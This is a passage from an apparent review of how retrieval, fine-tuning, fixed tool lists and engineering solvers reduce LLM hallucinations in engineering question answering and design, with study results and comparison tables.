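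| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with reworded copies | Fine-tuning with reworded copies, plus retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 87.5% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 58.5% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 87.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 82.6% |

Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval was much more accurate than fine-tuning. Training on reworded copies of the text helped the models learn the new facts, but adding fine-tuning to retrieval lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points in all three models. They suggest that fine-tuning may have damaged the models' other abilities.

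They also tested the models on anatomy, astronomy, biology, chemistry and prehistory, subjects that pretraining had already covered. They report that retrieval was consistently better than fine-tuning, though their table shows two exceptions in 30 comparisons. Adding fine-tuning to retrieval helped in 8 of the 30, made no difference in 5 and hurt in 17.

These smaller differences are less reliable. The researchers tried supplying one to five passages and reported the retrieval score for whichever number worked best on each test. On one anatomy test, Mistral's accuracy ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on the number of passages. On the questions about new events, Mistral scored nearly 30 points higher with retrieval than with even the better version of fine-tuning, a gap too large to be explained by the choice of how many passages to supply.

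The questions about new events also suited retrieval because GPT-4 had written each one from a single passage in the collection. For a design question, the search may have to find a clause, an exception elsewhere in the code and a value from a table.

### A building-code study that answers a different question

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*, Aqib, Hamza and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six models on 991 questions about the National Building Code of Canada and tested them on 445. Both the tuned and untuned models received the correct passage with each question, so the experiment measures whether fine-tuning helps a model answer from a passage it is given, and does not compare fine-tuning with retrieval.

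Aqib and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can improve the answers. But as in the TrafficSafetyGPT test, they measured how closely each answer's wording matched a reference, which is weak evidence of accuracy. Such a score can rank a wrong answer above a right one. If the reference is "The minimum width shall be 900 mm", the wrong answer "The minimum width shall be 600 mm" shares six of its seven words and gets an F1 score of 0.86, while the correct answer "900 mm" gets 0.44.

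In a separate test of the search methods, Elasticsearch, a keyword-based search program, did best. That test also rated passages by text similarity, so one with nearly the right wording but the wrong limit could score well.

| Study | What it compares | Is it a fair test of retrieval against fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Each method, both and neither, with the same models and questions | Yes, but on general knowledge |
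| Huang and colleagues, against Llama-3-8B-Tele-it | Two models from one family on the same questions | Partly, because two of the four combinations are missing |
| Huang and colleagues, against TelecomGPT | Different models on different questions | No |
| Aqib and colleagues | Tuned and untuned models, all given the right passage | No, it tests only fine-tuning |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | One model with and without verified data | No, it has no fine-tuned model |

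There is strong general evidence that retrieval is better for supplying new facts. No published study appears to have tested all four combinations on engineering questions, so the evidence is only suggestive for standards.

### Choosing from a fixed list of tools

Some engineering answers have to come from a fixed list, such as a firm's approved suppliers. *Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Model-Based Tool Recommendation* (2026) studied a website that recommends engineering software from a list of 82 tools. The study tested 12 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted a tool name as hallucinated if it was not on the list. The share of mentioned names that were hallucinated fell from 59–74% to 3.3–14.9% when the prompt included database records, the full list and a required output format.

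The study also tested these measures separately. The table gives the average for the three newer models in their standard mode.

| Added to the prompt | Names that were not on the list |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7% |
| Database records of relevant tools | 19.1% |
| The full list, with an instruction to use only those names | 8.2% |
| A required output format (JSON) | 81.8% |
| Records and list | 8.1% |
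| Records, list and format | 7.5% |

The first row overstates the problem because the models had not seen the list of tools. Among the 197 most common names that were not on the list, the researchers found no invented products. About 59% of the mentions of these names referred to real tools, such as Altium Designer, and the rest were near-matches to listed tools or vague labels such as "Practical Tips".

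The remaining rate is a problem for users. With all three measures in place, Claude Sonnet 4.6 named 19 tools per answer on average, and 13.3% of the names, about 2.5 per answer, were not on the list. 91.7% of its answers contained at least one unlisted name. A program can check every name against the list before the user sees it, so a firm does not have to rely on the model for this.

Requiring the output format without supplying the list raised the error rate. The format has a compulsory field for a tool name, and the researchers suggest that models fill it with whatever seems plausible, much as the finance models added invented amounts to their summaries. Part of the increase may come from the measurement, because the software probably undercounted errors in ordinary text. In a check of 50 answers, it missed 27 names in ordinary text but only one in the structured format. Letting the model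 enter "unknown" in the field might help, but the study did not test this.

### Placing generators with a solver

A fixed list cannot supply the result of a calculation. In their second follow-up experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to place up to three generators on a distribution feeder so as to minimise

power loss + 3 × Σ(V − 1)²

where V is the voltage magnitude at each bus, in per unit. The 40 scenarios were separate from the benchmark questions. The model proposed placements, a power-flow solver evaluated them, and the model used the results to make new proposals. Every method with a solver could evaluate at most ten placements.

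| Method | Found the best placement | Average gap from the best | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, one round of ten | 42.5% | 11.0% | 79 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, two rounds of five | 55% | 3.8% | 177 s |
| GPT-5.4 and solver, five rounds of two | 70% | 2.9% | 445 s |
| Random choices and solver | 23% | 8.9% | 0.025 s |
| Simple heuristic and solver | 55% | 21.8% | 0.024 s |
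| Step-by-step search and solver | 35% | 3.3% | 0.024 s |

One round and five rounds used the same number of evaluations, so the improvement from 42.5% to 70% came from seeing results between proposals. Random choices with a solver did about as well as GPT-5.4 alone.

The heuristic ranked locations by the load downstream and their depth in the network. It got six fewer scenarios right than the best GPT-5.4 version, a difference that could be chance. But its mistakes were much worse. Dividing the average gap by the share of wrong placements gives an average of 48% per mistake for the heuristic and about 10% for GPT-5.4.

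Neither method is necessary for problems this small. The largest scenario had 2,278 possible placements. If ten evaluations take 0.024 seconds, evaluating every placement takes about 5.5 seconds, or perhaps somewhat longer on a large feeder. This exhaustive search always finds the best placement, and the researchers used it to obtain their reference answers. A language model would be more useful here for turning an engineer's request into input for the solver.

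### Agents that write the solver's input

Liu and colleagues used this approach for the beam problems that Llama-3.3 70B had answered unevenly. The same model wrote a short program for OpenSeesPy, the Python version of OpenSees, and the solver calculated the support forces. More than 99% of runs were correct. The prompt contained a complete worked example. Without that example, accuracy on three new beam problems fell from at least 99.6% to zero.

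In most of the remaining errors, the model described the problem incorrectly to the solver, which then solved it as given. The model sometimes added a support at the free end of a beam, or spread a load from 0 to 2 metres when the question specified 1 to 2 metres.

A 10-metre beam has supports at its left end and its middle, and a 10 kN load at its free right end. The middle support pushes up with 20 kN and the left one pulls down with 10 kN. If the language model adds a support under the load, that support carries all 10 kN and the other two carry nothing. Forces and moments balance in both cases, so an equilibrium check would pass the wrong answer. The engineer has to compare the supports in the program with those in the drawing.

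Longer structural models give more opportunities for such errors. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the modelling of building frames among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. Ordinary code checks their work for duplicate parts and missing connections. The system averaged 99% on 20 frames, compared with 91% for an earlier design. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37% and GPT-4o scored zero when they wrote the program directly. Those two models are old and lacked the step-by-step rules that experts wrote for the agents, so the gap does not measure the benefit of using several agents.

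Geng and colleagues also examined errors in versions of the system that used only one language model. For a frame with storeys 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 metres high, one version put the top three floors at 13, 16 and 18 metres instead of 12, 14 and 15. Another left a load off one beam. A missing load is particularly dangerous because the program still runs and the forces look reasonable. On three larger frames, the full system was right in 80–100% of runs. The system handles only rectangular frames whose material stays elastic.

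A solver can also help a model repair a design. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, checked each design with a finite-element solver and a program containing design-code limits. For example, if a beam sagged 21% more than allowed, the next prompt included that figure and an instruction to use a deeper section or a stronger material. The model had up to ten attempts. Across 44 design cases, the share of runs that passed the checks rose from 56.8% to 98.6%.

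A single prompt, one agent with tools and a team of agents all scored 56.8% without this feedback, so the extra agents did not cause the improvement. About six of the 440 runs with feedback still failed, all of them on frames, and the system reported them as failures. On a set of nine cases, removing the retrieval of code clauses left the pass rate at 100%, so the repairs did not depend on retrieval, though it still gave engineers a clause to look up.

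The program that guided the repairs also checked the final designs, so a design could pass and still violate a clause that Luo and colleagues had not programmed. The team that builds such a checker has to keep its limits up to date, as it does with the documents for retrieval.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

These methods correct different errors, so a team should first find out which errors its model makes. The team can test this by putting the right clause in the prompt. If the answer becomes correct, the model lacked the fact, and retrieval is likely to help. If the model quotes the clause correctly but calculates the wrong deflection, it needs a solver.

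| Fault | Remedy the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Retrieval, or verified data in the prompt | Strong for general knowledge, moderate for engineering | Whether the search found the right clause and the model read it correctly |
| Outdated edition | Retrieval with a filter for the edition | Indirect, since none of these studies compared editions | Whether the model used the supplied value or an older one from memory |
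| Wrong calculation | A solver, with the model writing its input | Strong for beams and simple frames | Supports, loads, units and connections in the input |
| Wrong format | Supervised fine-tuning on facts the model already knows | Moderate | Whether the model invents values to fill the format |
| Unwarranted confidence | Training that rewards abstention or accurate confidence | Moderate, from general questions | Calibration on the firm's own questions, and unnecessary abstentions |
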